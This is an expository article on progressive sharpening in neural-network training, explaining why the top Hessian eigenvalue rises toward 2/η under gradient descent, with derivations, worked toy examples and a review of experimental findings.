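# Progressive sharpening: why the top Hessian eigenvalue rises toward 2/η during gradient descent

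## Sharpness, gradient descent and the number 2/η

Gradient descent trains a neural network by lowering its error on the training examples step by step. As the error falls, the error surface usually becomes more strongly curved. The largest curvature rises until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, which sets the length of each step. The curvature then hovers near that value while the error continues to fall unevenly. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, named the rise progressive sharpening and the phase that follows it the edge of stability.

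Researchers have got much further in explaining why the curvature stops growing at 2/η than why it grows at all. According to the survey *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), there is still no quantitative explanation of the growth in realistic nonlinear networks. Work on both questions uses the same few tools from calculus and linear algebra.

### The loss and its curvature

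A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights. Write θ for the full list of them, p for how many there are, and fᵢ(θ) for the network's output on training example i (a single number, to keep things simple). Each of the n examples has a label yᵢ, the answer the network ought to give. The training loss L(θ) measures how far the outputs lie from the labels. With the squared loss it is

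L(θ) = (1/2n) Σᵢ (fᵢ(θ) − yᵢ)².

The examples stay the same throughout training, so L depends on the weights alone. The gradient ∇L(θ) is the list of its first derivatives, one per weight, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent steps the opposite way, again and again:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ).

Full-batch gradient descent computes each step from the loss over all n examples. Most practical training estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time, which adds noise.

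As η shrinks toward zero, the steps become shorter and the path approaches a smooth curve called gradient flow, the solution of dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). Time along the curve is the number of steps multiplied by η, so 100 steps at η = 0.01 and 50 steps at η = 0.02 both correspond to time 1.

The Hessian H(θ) is the p × p matrix of all second derivatives of L. For a direction v of unit length, vᵀHv is the curvature of the loss along v, which is the rate at which the slope changes in that direction. Since H is symmetric, it has p mutually perpendicular eigenvectors, directions q that H only rescales, so that Hq = aq. The eigenvalue a is the curvature along q, and it is negative where the surface bends downward.

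The sharpness, S(θ), is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the greatest curvature in any direction. Its eigenvector u is the sharpest direction. Other literature uses "sharpness" for various quantities that are supposed to predict how well a network does on new examples. Cohen and colleagues explicitly make no such claim for theirs, and none is implied here.

### Where 2/η comes from

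Take a loss with a single parameter, L(x) = ½ax² + bx + c, with a > 0. Its curvature is a at every point and its minimum lies at m = −b/a. The slope at x is ax + b, which is the same as a(x − m), so a gradient descent step gives

xₜ₊₁ − m = (1 − ηa)(xₜ − m).

Each gradient descent step multiplies the error by the same number, 1 − ηa. If ηa is below 1, the multiplier is a positive fraction and the iterate approaches the minimum from one side. If ηa is between 1 and 2, the multiplier is negative but smaller than 1 in size, so the iterate crosses the minimum at each step and lands closer to it than before. If ηa is above 2, the iterate crosses the minimum and lands farther away each time, so the error grows exponentially. At the border, a = 2/η, the iterate alternates between two points forever.

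The 2 in 2/η arises because a gradient descent step can overshoot the minimum and still end closer to it. On a one-dimensional quadratic with curvature a, the slope at distance d from the minimum is ad, so the step has length ηad. The step ends closer to the minimum as long as it is shorter than 2d, which means a < 2/η.

Gradient flow has no such threshold, because its error on the same loss decays as e^(−at) for every positive a. The threshold comes from taking steps of finite length, so any explanation of why the sharpness stops at 2/η has to involve those steps. The sharpness also tends to rise along gradient flow, so finite steps are not needed for its growth.

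A quadratic loss in many parameters has a constant Hessian. In coordinates along the Hessian's eigenvectors, each gradient descent step multiplies each coordinate's distance from the minimum by 1 − ηa, where a is the eigenvalue for that direction. As η increases, the direction with the largest eigenvalue is therefore the first to diverge. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by running gradient descent on a two-dimensional quadratic with curvatures 20 and 1 at two slightly different learning rates.

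| Learning rate | Threshold 2/η | Multiplier, curvature 20 | Multiplier, curvature 1 | Error left after 20 steps (curvature 20; curvature 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 22.2 | −0.8 | 0.91 | 1.2%; 15% |
| 0.11 | 18.2 | −1.2 | 0.89 | 3,834%; 9.7% |

At a step size of 0.09, both errors shrink. At 0.11, the error along the flat direction shrinks slightly faster than at 0.09, but the error along the sharp direction flips sign and grows by a fifth at every step. The loss can still fall for a while before it diverges. If the second run starts with an error of 1 along the flat direction and only 0.001 along the sharp one, the loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.02 in the first 20 steps, then rises back above 0.5 by step 30. The run avoids divergence only if it starts with exactly zero error along the sharp direction, which has probability zero for a random start.

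The second-order Taylor expansion of a neural network's loss around θ is a quadratic with Hessian H(θ). If S(θ) exceeds 2/η, gradient descent on this quadratic would diverge along u. It may behave differently on the true loss, which is not quadratic and matches the expansion only near θ.

Classical optimization theory draws the same line from the other side. Suppose the sharpness never exceeds some number ℓ, and write g for the gradient at the current point. A step of −ηg changes the loss by −η‖g‖² because of the slope, and curvature can add back at most ½ℓη²‖g‖². The loss therefore falls by at least

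½η(2 − ηℓ)‖g‖²,

which is positive whenever η < 2/ℓ. This is the descent lemma, and Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, describe it as a common guide for choosing a learning rate, with 1/ℓ, the value that maximizes the guaranteed decrease, as a popular pick. The lemma takes ℓ as given in advance. Once the sharpness itself moves during training, a learning rate that was safe at the start may not remain so.

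### Two parts of the Hessian

For the squared loss, the Hessian splits into two pieces that behave very differently. Let rᵢ = fᵢ(θ) − yᵢ be the error on example i, and let gᵢ = ∇fᵢ(θ) be the gradient of the network's output on that example with respect to the weights. Differentiating the loss once gives ∇L = (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢgᵢ. Differentiating again, the product rule produces two sums:

H = (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ + (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ∇²fᵢ.

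The first sum is the Gauss–Newton term. Its curvature along a direction v is the average of (gᵢ·v)², which is never negative. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, point out that this term is exactly the Hessian of the loss when the network is replaced by its linear approximation at the current weights.

The second sum, the residual term, is the curvature of the network's outputs weighted by the errors, and it can have eigenvalues of either sign. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2019), in *The asymptotic spectrum of the Hessian of DNN throughout training*, treat it as a perturbation of the first term that vanishes as the network converges to a perfect fit. In practice, as Cohen and colleagues note, the Gauss–Newton term tends to dominate, and its largest eigenvalue is usually close to the sharpness.

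That eigenvalue can also be read off a smaller matrix. Stack the gradients gᵢ as the rows of a matrix J, with n rows and p columns. The Gauss–Newton term is then JᵀJ/n, a p × p matrix. Multiplying in the other order gives K = JJᵀ, which is n × n and has the entries

Kᵢⱼ = gᵢ · gⱼ.

This is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. If the entry Kᵢⱼ is large, a small weight change that raises the output on example i also raises it on example j. Under gradient flow, the error vector r obeys dr/dt = −Kr/n, so errors along an eigenvector of K with a large eigenvalue shrink quickly.

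JᵀJ and JJᵀ have the same nonzero eigenvalues. Suppose Kv = λv with λ not zero, and multiply both sides by Jᵀ. The result is JᵀJ(Jᵀv) = λ(Jᵀv), so Jᵀv is an eigenvector of JᵀJ with the same eigenvalue. (It cannot be the zero vector, because then Kv = J(Jᵀv) would be zero too.) The argument runs equally well in the other direction. *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) reaches the same conclusion through the singular value decomposition of the matrix. So

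largest eigenvalue of the Gauss–Newton term = (largest eigenvalue of K)/n.

For a network with a million weights and a thousand training examples, the Gauss–Newton term has a million eigenvalues, but at most a thousand are nonzero. These are the nonzero eigenvalues of the thousand-by-thousand NTK matrix, divided by the number of examples n. When the network fits the data perfectly, the residual term is zero, so the sharpness is exactly the top NTK eigenvalue divided by n. Many papers on sharpening therefore track the kernel and hardly mention the Hessian.

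### What cannot sharpen

On a quadratic loss the Hessian is constant, so the sharpness stays the same whether gradient descent converges or diverges. The threshold 2/η is derived from a quadratic loss, but progressive sharpening cannot occur on one.

Under squared loss the same holds for any model that is linear in its parameters, meaning fᵢ(θ) = φᵢ·θ + cᵢ with fixed vectors φᵢ and numbers cᵢ. Here gᵢ is φᵢ, the second derivatives ∇²fᵢ are zero, and the Hessian is (1/n) Σᵢ φᵢφᵢᵀ for all θ. A cubic polynomial qualifies because it is linear in its coefficients. A network of two linear layers does not, even though its output is linear in its input, because the weights of one layer multiply those of the other.

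Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) prove in *On the linearity of large non-linear models* that the NTK is constant if and only if the model is linear in its parameters. Such a model clearly has a constant kernel. The converse is less obvious because the kernel contains only the inner products of the gradients gᵢ, which would not change if all the gradients rotated together. The theorem shows that this cannot happen as the parameters change.

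Some real networks come close to this case. Liu and colleagues show that for networks with a linear output layer, under the standard NTK scaling of the weights, the second derivatives of the output shrink like 1/√m as the width m (the number of units per layer) grows, while the first derivatives keep their size. In the limit the model becomes linear in its weights, so the kernel and the sharpness of the squared loss stay constant during training. This result fails if the network has a nonlinear function on the output or a narrow layer in the middle. Agarwala, Pedregosa and Pennington (2022), in *Second-Order Regression Models Exhibit Progressive Sharpening to the Edge of Stability*, accordingly call sharpening an intrinsically nonlinear phenomenon.

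The restriction to squared loss matters because, with other losses, each product gᵢgᵢᵀ in the Gauss–Newton term carries a weight, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the output, which can change even if the gradients gᵢ do not. Take the logistic loss, common in classification, with one weight and one example: L(w) = log(1 + e^(−w)). The model is linear, but the curvature of the loss is about 0.045 at w = −3 and 0.25 at w = 0, so the sharpness rises as gradient descent moves from −3 toward 0. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that this effect can raise the sharpness above 2/η in a small network while the set of active units stays fixed.

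### The sharpening rate

How fast does the sharpness change as training moves the weights? Along gradient flow the chain rule answers at once. The weights move with velocity −∇L, so

dS/dt = ∇S · dθ/dt = −∇L · ∇S = α.

The quantity α is the sharpening rate, which Damian and colleagues introduced as the progressive sharpening coefficient. A single gradient descent step changes the sharpness by about ηα, as long as the step is short enough for the first-order estimate to hold. Some authors include η in the definition of gradient flow so that one unit of time matches one step, and then the rate is ηα. If α is positive, a short step that reduces the loss also increases the sharpness.

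The gradient of the sharpness involves third derivatives of the loss. At any point S = uᵀHu, where u is the sharpest direction at unit length. Move one weight θₖ a little. Both H and u change, but the change in u contributes nothing: it enters as 2(∂u/∂θₖ)ᵀHu = 2S(∂u/∂θₖ)ᵀu, and a vector of fixed length can only change at right angles to itself, so the last product is zero. What remains is uᵀ(∂H/∂θₖ)u, or in one formula for all weights,

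∇S = ∇³L(u, u),

where ∇³L is the array of third derivatives of L with u inserted in two of its three slots. The formula requires that the largest eigenvalue be unique. Where two eigenvalues tie for the top, the sharpness is the larger of two crossing quantities and may have a kink there instead of a gradient. The same third derivatives will matter again at the threshold, where oscillation along u pushes the weights in the direction −∇S.

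On a quadratic all third derivatives are zero, so α is zero, in agreement with the direct argument. For a network under squared loss one can see what has to be present for the Gauss–Newton term to move. Differentiating gᵢ along gradient flow gives

dgᵢ/dt = −(1/n) Σⱼ rⱼ (∇²fᵢ)gⱼ.

The gradients change only if the outputs have nonzero second derivatives and some errors are still nonzero. The residual term contains these second derivatives, so even when it contributes little to the sharpness, it can reflect the mechanism that changes the larger term. Dauphin and colleagues likewise describe the residual term as encoding the changes in the NTK.

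Nothing in this calculus fixes the sign of α. Consider a model with one weight, f(w) = w², one example, and the label 1. The loss is ½(w² − 1)², with a minimum at w = 1. The Gauss–Newton term is 4w², the residual term is 2(w² − 1), and their sum, the sharpness, is 6w² − 2. Multiplying out −L′S′ gives

α = 24w²(1 − w²).

On the way from w = 0.5 to the minimum, the sharpness rises from −0.5 to 4 and α is positive throughout. From w = 1.5, the sharpness falls from 11.5 to the same 4 and α is negative throughout. The learning rate determines whether gradient descent can converge to that minimum. At η = 0.4 the threshold 2/η is 5, and a run from w = 0.5 converges. At η = 0.6 the threshold is 3.33, which is below the sharpness of 4, so iterates near the minimum move away.

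So the same model sharpens or flattens depending on where it starts. To explain progressive sharpening, we need to know why α is positive for ordinary networks on ordinary data, and why it stays positive for most of training. Work on the threshold usually assumes this. Damian and colleagues explicitly assume α > 0, and they note that sharpening occurs only for particular loss functions, whereas the feedback that halts it is general. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, also leave aside why α is positive and call it theoretically unexplained.

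## What is seen when networks are trained

The sharpening rate α can be positive or negative even in a model with one weight, so we can only find out whether ordinary networks sharpen by measuring them. Most later work starts from the measurements of Cohen and colleagues, who tracked the sharpness of many kinds of network during full-batch gradient descent. Full-batch training is slow, but it has no sampling noise, so the data, architecture, starting weights and learning rate determine the whole run.

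### A small network on 5,000 images

The main example is a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 200 units each and tanh activations. It learns to classify the first 5,000 images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers and the network has ten outputs, one per class, so it has 656,810 weights and biases. Under the squared loss, the target output is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other nine.

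The Hessian of this network has more than 400 billion entries, far too many to write out during training. Eigenvalue algorithms avoid this by using only the product of the Hessian with one vector at a time, which takes about as much computation as a few gradients. Even so, Cohen and colleagues measured the sharpness at intervals instead of at every step, and in their largest experiments they used only part of the data to compute it.

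The first experiment used a learning rate of 2/600, chosen to keep the sharpness below the threshold 2/η = 600 for the whole run. Training stopped when the network correctly classified 99% of the training images. After a brief dip at the start, the sharpness rose until the end. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the sharpness of the same network also rose for most of the run but fell near the end, for a reason specific to that loss.

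At a learning rate of 0.01 the threshold 2/η is 200, and the sharpness reached it partway through training. Cohen and colleagues paused the run there, computed the sharpest direction and then tracked the weights' position along it. The weights began to swing from side to side, a little farther at each step, as they would on a quadratic loss with curvature above the threshold. For about 200 steps the swings were too small to matter, and the loss kept falling smoothly. Around step 215 the loss spiked, but it came down again rather than diverging and continued to fall unevenly over the 1,000 steps recorded.

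They also tested how well a quadratic describes the loss surface. Partway through a squared-loss run at η = 2/200, they replaced the true loss with its second-order Taylor expansion at the current weights and continued gradient descent on the expansion. When they switched at steps 2,000, 3,000 or 4,000, before the sharpness had reached the threshold, the loss on the expansion stayed close to the real network's loss. When they switched at steps 5,000, 6,000 or 7,000, at the edge of stability, the expansion diverged quickly while real training continued to make progress. During the rise, a quadratic therefore predicts the next stretch of the loss curve well, but its Hessian is constant, so it cannot reproduce the rise in sharpness.

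Runs at other learning rates followed the same course. The loss fell smoothly until the sharpness reached 2/η. After that, the loss fell unevenly and the sharpness stayed at or slightly above 2/η. The excess over 2/η was tiny with the squared loss but larger with cross-entropy, and Cohen and colleagues could not explain why. Training was always slower at a learning rate small enough to keep the sharpness below 2/η throughout. With cross-entropy, the network needed 3,700 steps at such a rate and 1,000 at a larger one.

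Other large eigenvalues of the Hessian also grow during training. On the same network, Cohen and colleagues tracked the six largest at four learning rates for each loss, and all six rose and then levelled off. Under the squared loss, each settled just above 2/η, whereas under cross-entropy some of the smaller ones levelled off below it.

Cohen and colleagues found the same pattern in eleven networks trained on the same images, some fully connected and some convolutional (networks that scan an image with small filters), using several nonlinear functions and both losses. The sharpness also rose to 2/η in a Transformer, the architecture behind language models, and in a 20-layer linear network trained on random data. With momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, the sharpness rises to a different threshold that depends on the momentum setting.

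The sharpness does not always level off exactly at 2/η. In networks with ReLU, a nonlinear function with a kink at zero, it sometimes began to level off slightly below that value. A likely reason is that even a short step can carry some units across their kinks, so the second derivatives at the current weights describe the nearby surface poorly. Another deviation occurs with batch normalization, which rescales the activity inside a network using the averages and spreads of a batch of examples. At very small learning rates, the sharpness at the successive weight settings levelled off somewhat below 2/η. When Cohen and colleagues measured it at eight points on the line between one setting and the next, the largest value did reach 2/η. They do not know why only these networks require these intermediate measurements.

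### How far the sharpness can rise

At an ordinary learning rate, the sharpness S stops rising near the threshold 2/η, so we can't tell from such a run how large it would otherwise become. To find out, Cohen and colleagues approximated gradient flow with the Runge–Kutta method, a standard procedure for solving differential equations. They kept the calculation stable by shortening its steps in proportion to 1/S as S grew. The result is roughly what gradient descent would do if it never became unstable.

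This experiment used the full CIFAR-10 training set of 50,000 images and VGG, a standard convolutional architecture, with batch normalization. The paper lists the 11-layer version in its experimental details but the 19-layer version in one caption. The sharpness rose from 6.38 to a peak of 2,227.6.

For this network's sharpness to stay below the threshold 2/η throughout training, η must be smaller than 2/2,227.6, or about 0.000897, because the greatest sharpness on the path is 2,227.6. Gradient flow took 14.91 units of time to reach 99% accuracy, and each step of gradient descent covers η units of time, so gradient descent at a stable learning rate would need at least 14.91/0.000897 = 16,622 steps. At η = 0.16, the same network reached 99% in 329 steps. The threshold at that rate is 12.5, only about twice the initial sharpness.

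A step at η = 0.16 is 178 times as long as the longest stable step, but using it reduces the number of steps by a factor of only about 50. The 329 steps cover about 53 units of time, three and a half times as much as gradient flow took, so training at the edge of stability makes less progress per unit of time than gradient flow. It still takes far less computation because each step covers so much more time.

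Cohen and colleagues made the same comparison for a VGG without batch normalization and for a 32-layer ResNet, a network with shortcut connections between layers. They had to stop gradient flow early on both networks, because high sharpness forces the Runge–Kutta steps to be very short. The greatest sharpness in these two rows is therefore a lower bound on the greatest sharpness over full training.

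| Network | Training accuracy reached | Initial sharpness | Greatest sharpness | Largest stable η (rounded down) | Steps at that η | Steps at a larger η |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG with batch normalization | 99% | 6.38 | 2,227.6 | 0.000897 | 16,622 | 329 (η = 0.16) |
| VGG without batch normalization | 37.1% | 0.64 | 2,461.8 | 0.00081 | 9,876 | 355 (η = 0.16) |
| ResNet with batch normalization | 43.2% | 1.07 | 760.6 | 0.0026 | 26,923 | 99 (η = 2.0) |

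The sharpness values are approximate because they come from only 5,000 of the 50,000 images. The gaps are so large, though, that this hardly affects the conclusion that stable learning rates are impractical for these networks.

The rise also undermines the textbook learning rate of 1/ℓ. On the tanh network, Cohen and colleagues compared a constant learning rate of 1 divided by the initial sharpness with a rule that recomputes the sharpness S at every step and sets η to 1/S. The constant rate did better, even though it soon became too large by the textbook standard and the loss often went up. The 1/S rule made the steps ever shorter as the network sharpened. A rule of 1.9/S, which allows nearly the longest stable step, also did worse than the corresponding constant rate.

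### Separating the growth from the stop

On the tanh network, runs at different learning rates follow the same curve of sharpness against time (η times the number of steps) until each reaches its own threshold of 2/η. This suggests that the rise and its end have different causes.

Cohen and colleagues also compared the weights of gradient descent after t/η steps with those of gradient flow at time t. To save disk space, they stored random low-dimensional projections of the weights and measured the distance between the projections. The distance was almost zero until the sharpness reached 2/η, and it began to grow right afterwards.

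While the sharpness is below 2/η, taking longer steps does not change the curve it follows, so finite step size does not cause the growth. The data, architecture and starting weights determine the path and the sharpness at every point on it. The learning rate determines how fast gradient descent moves along this path and where it leaves.

For networks that behave this way, we can predict how gradient descent will behave at any learning rate from the gradient flow path. Let S₀ be the initial sharpness and S_max the greatest sharpness on the path. If η is below 2/S_max, gradient descent follows the path to the end. If η is between 2/S_max and 2/S₀, it follows the path until the sharpness reaches 2/η, then enters the edge of stability. For the VGG with batch normalization, this range runs from about 0.0009 to 0.31. Its ends differ by a factor of 349, which is the ratio of S_max to S₀, so the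 more a network sharpens, the wider the range of learning rates that lead to the edge of stability.

Other networks leave the gradient flow path from the start. Among the networks trained on the 5,000 images, gradient descent tracked gradient flow in all those whose loss had no kinks, and in some but not all of those with kinks. It also tracked gradient flow for the VGGs and the ResNet, which have kinks, but not for the Transformer or the 20-layer linear network. The Transformer's sharpness still rose along gradient flow, so the growth there doesn't require finite steps either, but its gradient flow curve doesn't give the sharpness under gradient descent.

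Yoo, Song and Yun (2025), in *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example*, found the same close tracking in their runs. The sharpness of gradient flow eventually leveled off in their experiment, as the loss approached zero and the errors that drive changes in the output gradients disappeared.

Tracking shows that the growth before the threshold does not come from the learning rate. It does not show whether the sharpness then stays at 2/η because something holds it down or because the tendency to sharpen has run out. Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate in the middle of a run and found that the tendency remained. They trained the tanh network at η = 2/200 until it was at the edge of stability, with the sharpness near 200. At step 6,000 they cut η to 2/300, which raised the threshold to 300. The sharpness began to rise at once and stopped only when it reached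 the new threshold.

Cohen and colleagues repeated the learning rate cut with the tanh network and a convolutional ReLU network, under both losses. Each time, the sharpness immediately began rising again and continued until it reached the new threshold or training ended. If the tendency to sharpen had ended at 200, the sharpness would have stayed there after the cut. In the previous section's terms, α was still positive at the edge of stability, and something that depends on the learning rate was cancelling its effect. They compare this to constrained optimization, in which gradient descent keeps reducing the loss but the sharpness may not exceed 2/η.

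### Earlier signs

Parts of this picture were published before 2021, several of them in work on small-batch training, known as stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Stanisław Jastrzębski and colleagues tracked the sharpness during SGD in *On the Relation Between the Sharpest Directions of DNN Loss* (2018). It rose to a peak early in training, and the peak was lower with a larger learning rate or smaller batches. SGD soon reached a region where its average step overshot the minimum along the sharpest direction, and a step in that direction alone would have raised the loss.

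Jastrzębski and colleagues also ran a version of SGD that removes the part of each step along the sharpest direction. Cohen and colleagues recount that the sharpness then rose more than usual, which suggests that movement along the sharpest direction helps hold the sharpness down. Because the sharpness still grew without that movement, the result is evidence about what stops the growth.

Also in 2018, Lei Wu, Chao Ma and Weinan E studied which minima a training algorithm can settle in. The review *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020) summarizes their stability argument. An algorithm can stay at a minimum only if small disturbances die out there, which for full-batch gradient descent requires the top Hessian eigenvalue to be below 2/η. SGD has to meet a further requirement, so gradient descent can settle in minima that SGD will leave. In the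 review's example, a network was trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with gradient descent until training was almost finished, and then with SGD. After the switch, the weights left the nearby minimum and settled in another with a slightly lower error on test images.

Wu, Ma and E found that the sharpness at the end of training was approximately 2/η. Stability explains only why it cannot be above 2/η, since any flatter minimum would also be stable. Cohen and colleagues point out that progressive sharpening explains why it is close to 2/η, because the sharpness rises during training until it reaches that limit.

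In *Neural Spectrum Alignment*, Kopitkov and Indelman (2019) found mainly that the neural tangent kernel changes dramatically during training, with its leading eigenfunctions aligning toward the function the network learns. They also measured the kernel's largest eigenvalue during full-batch gradient descent with the squared loss, and it rose until it levelled off at 2/η. That eigenvalue tracks the sharpness, up to the factor n, so they had in effect recorded both progressive sharpening and its end.

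*The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), by Jastrzębski and colleagues, came closest to predicting the whole pattern. They conjectured that SGD increases the sharpness while training is stable and decreases it once training becomes unstable. The break-even point is where training first reaches the limit of stability. For full batches, their stability condition reduces to a sharpness of at most 2/η, so the conjecture amounts to progressive sharpening followed by the edge of stability. But they ran no full-batch experiments, and Cohen and colleagues report that with smaller batches the sharpness does not stay anywhere near the limit in Jastrzębski's formula.

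### What makes the rise larger or smaller

The size of the rise varies greatly between networks. To study it without the 2/η threshold interfering, Cohen and colleagues used gradient flow and recorded the maximum sharpness along each path.

The top Hessian eigenvalue rises more in deeper networks and on larger datasets. Fully connected tanh networks of width 200 sharpened more with each hidden layer added, from one to four, under both cross-entropy and squared loss, with five random initializations per depth. Cohen and colleagues tested dataset size only with cross-entropy, and found that a network with two hidden layers of width 200 sharpened more when trained on a larger part of CIFAR-10. Yoo and colleagues found the same effects of depth and dataset size in tanh networks with squared loss.

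How much the sharpness rises also depends on how hard the labels are to fit. In a toy task, a network with one hidden layer of 100 tanh units was trained to fit 20 evenly spaced points on a Chebyshev polynomial, a curve that crosses zero as many times as its degree and stays between −1 and 1. Before the loss fell to 0.05, the sharpness rose by a factor of 1.2 for degree 3, 3.2 for degree 4, and 63.5 for degree 5. The architecture and the 20 input points were the same in all three cases, so the difference came from the labels alone.

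With the degree-3 labels, the learning rates that take training from the gradient flow path to the edge of stability span a factor of only 1.2. On such a task, a learning rate that stays stable throughout can be quite reasonable. The contrast with the VGG shows how much the threshold's practical importance depends on the problem.

Theory predicts that, under the squared loss, sharpening disappears in the infinite-width limit of the NTK scaling. Cohen and colleagues tested whether sharpening fades as networks approach that limit. They trained tanh networks with two hidden layers and widths of 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 on 5,000 images with cross-entropy, using five random initializations for each width. Under the NTK scaling, the ratio of maximum to initial sharpness, S_max/S₀, fell as the width grew, in line with the theoretical limit of 1. With ordinary scaling the ratio also fell,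 but it is unclear whether it tends to 1, and the maximum sharpness did not clearly decrease between widths 512 and 1,024.

Yoo and colleagues did not find this trend with the squared loss. The key factors they list are dataset size, depth, batch size and the learning rate of SGD, but not width. The two results do not directly contradict each other because they come from different losses. Cross-entropy is harder to interpret because the late fall in sharpness limits how high the peak can get, so Yoo and colleagues used the squared loss in their comparisons. Their result is compatible with the theory, which describes a limit and does not require a steady decline at ordinary widths.

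The VGGs and the ResNet also show that width does little to prevent progressive sharpening in practice. Cohen and colleagues suggest that either the effect of width does not carry over to such architectures, or it does but the widths people use are still too narrow for it to matter much. Their experiments do not show which is correct.

### Where the sharpness falls

The sharpness often dips at the very beginning of training. Cohen and colleagues saw this more often with squared loss than with cross-entropy, and in most networks the dip was very slight. Combining squared loss with batch normalization sometimes produced a much larger drop. In one convolutional ReLU network, the sharpness started high, fell steeply as soon as training began, and never returned to its initial value.

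If the learning rate is large enough, the threshold 2/η is below the initial sharpness. Gradient descent is then unstable from the start, and the condition for progressive sharpening does not hold. Aitor Lewkowycz and colleagues showed in 2020 that training may still succeed. The weights oscillate, and the quadratic approximation predicts that they will diverge, but they sometimes reach a flatter region where the learning rate is stable. Lewkowycz and colleagues called this a catapult. Cohen and colleagues suggest that one could think of the edge of stability as an endless series of very small catapults.

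The ResNet in the table seems to be a mild example. At η = 2.0 the threshold is 1, slightly below the initial sharpness of 1.07, yet the network trained to completion in 807 steps. The sharpness was computed on a subset of the images, so the difference between 1 and 1.07 may not be meaningful, but the sharpness had no room for a long rise below the threshold.

Adversarial training departs from the pattern later on. It replaces each training image with a slightly altered copy chosen to maximize the network's error, so that the network learns to withstand such alterations. In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, Feng and Paudice (2026) ran full-batch gradient descent with the squared loss on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from four classes, using a fully connected network, a convolutional network, a ResNet and a Vision Transformer. In the main experiments, the alterations changed each colour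 value by at most 2, 3 or 4 on a scale of 255.

In ordinary training, the sharpness of these networks rose and then oscillated around 2/η, except in the fully connected network at η = 0.005. In adversarial training it also rose at first, but then oscillated around a level that drifted downward. In Feng and Paudice's leading example, it ended far below 2/η. The loss oscillated and continued to fall. They saw the same pattern with a stronger method of generating the alterations, with a limit on the total size of the alteration instead of on each colour value, with photographs of house numbers, and with 600 or 800 images.

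Adversarial training changes the loss function at every step, because the worst alteration depends on the current weights. This change alone is not enough to produce the decline. When Feng and Paudice altered the images given to a convolutional network at random at each step, the sharpness behaved much as in ordinary training. The choice of the worst alteration therefore seems to matter.

A model with two weights x and y shows how that choice can lower the final sharpness. The ordinary loss is ℓ(xy), where ℓ is quadratic near zero and linear farther out. The adversarial loss is the largest value the ordinary loss can reach when x shifts by up to c in either direction, which is ℓ((|x| + c)|y|). The ordinary loss is zero wherever x or y is zero, and gradient descent on it ends at a point (0, y) with sharpness y², just below 2/η. The adversarial loss is zero only where y = 0, because |x| + c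 is always positive, and the sharpness there is (|x| + c)².

Feng and Paudice prove that, for small learning rates and under mild conditions, x ends up no larger than a constant times √η. The final sharpness is then at most of order η + c², which is much smaller than 2/η if η and c are small. The model addresses the final level of the sharpness but not its initial rise, because from the model's starting point even gradient flow without an opponent would end above 2/η. The model's sharpness also accounts for how the worst shift changes with the weights, whereas the measurements on real networks hold the altered images fixed. Feng and Paudice leave a general mechanism for the decline to future work.

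### The missing explanation

None of these experiments explains why the sharpness rises. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they did not know. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, an April 2026 paper co-written by Jeremy Cohen, still lists the question among its ten open directions. Open Direction 8 covers why curvature tends to rise when nothing pushes it down, and whether the cause lies in particular properties of the architecture or the data. It also includes how the limit on curvature affects the features a network learns, and why that limit sometimes improves performance on new examples.

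In experiments, adding layers increases the rise in sharpness on the same images, and harder labels increase it in the same network. A theory that refers only to architecture or only to data therefore cannot predict the size of the rise. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* lists deep linear networks, whose output is the input multiplied by one weight matrix after another, as one setting in which researchers have proved that sharpness rises.

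## Layers that multiply each other

In a deep linear network, the layers multiply each other. The derivative of a product with respect to one factor contains the other factors, so the other layers scale the gradient of the output with respect to each layer. If the weights start small and fitting the labels requires larger outputs, the weights have to grow during training, which enlarges these gradients. The Gauss–Newton term of the Hessian consists of products of these gradients, so it grows too.

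The multiplication of layers has the most complete mathematical theory of any proposed cause of progressive sharpening. The mechanism works under gradient flow, so it helps explain why the sharpness rises but not why the rise ends at 2/η.

### Two weights and one example

The smallest network of this kind has two weights, u and v, and one training example with input 1 and label y. Its output is uv and its loss is

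L(u, v) = ½(uv − y)².

The loss is r²/2, where r = uv − y is the error. Its derivative is rv with respect to u and ru with respect to v. If v is close to zero, changing u hardly changes the output, so u gets almost no gradient. The Hessian has v² and u² on its diagonal and 2uv − y in both off-diagonal entries.

Suppose both weights start at the same small value x. Their derivatives are then equal, so the weights stay equal, and x grows until x² = y. One eigenvector of the Hessian is the direction (1, 1), in which both weights grow together, and the curvature along it is 3x² − y. The other is (1, −1), in which one weight grows while the other shrinks, with curvature y − x². The sharpness is therefore y − x² while x² is below y/2, and 3x² − y after that. With y = 4 the values are:

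| Output uv | Loss | Curvature along (1, 1) | Curvature along (1, −1) | Sharpness | Gauss–Newton part, u² + v² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | −4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.5 | −1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

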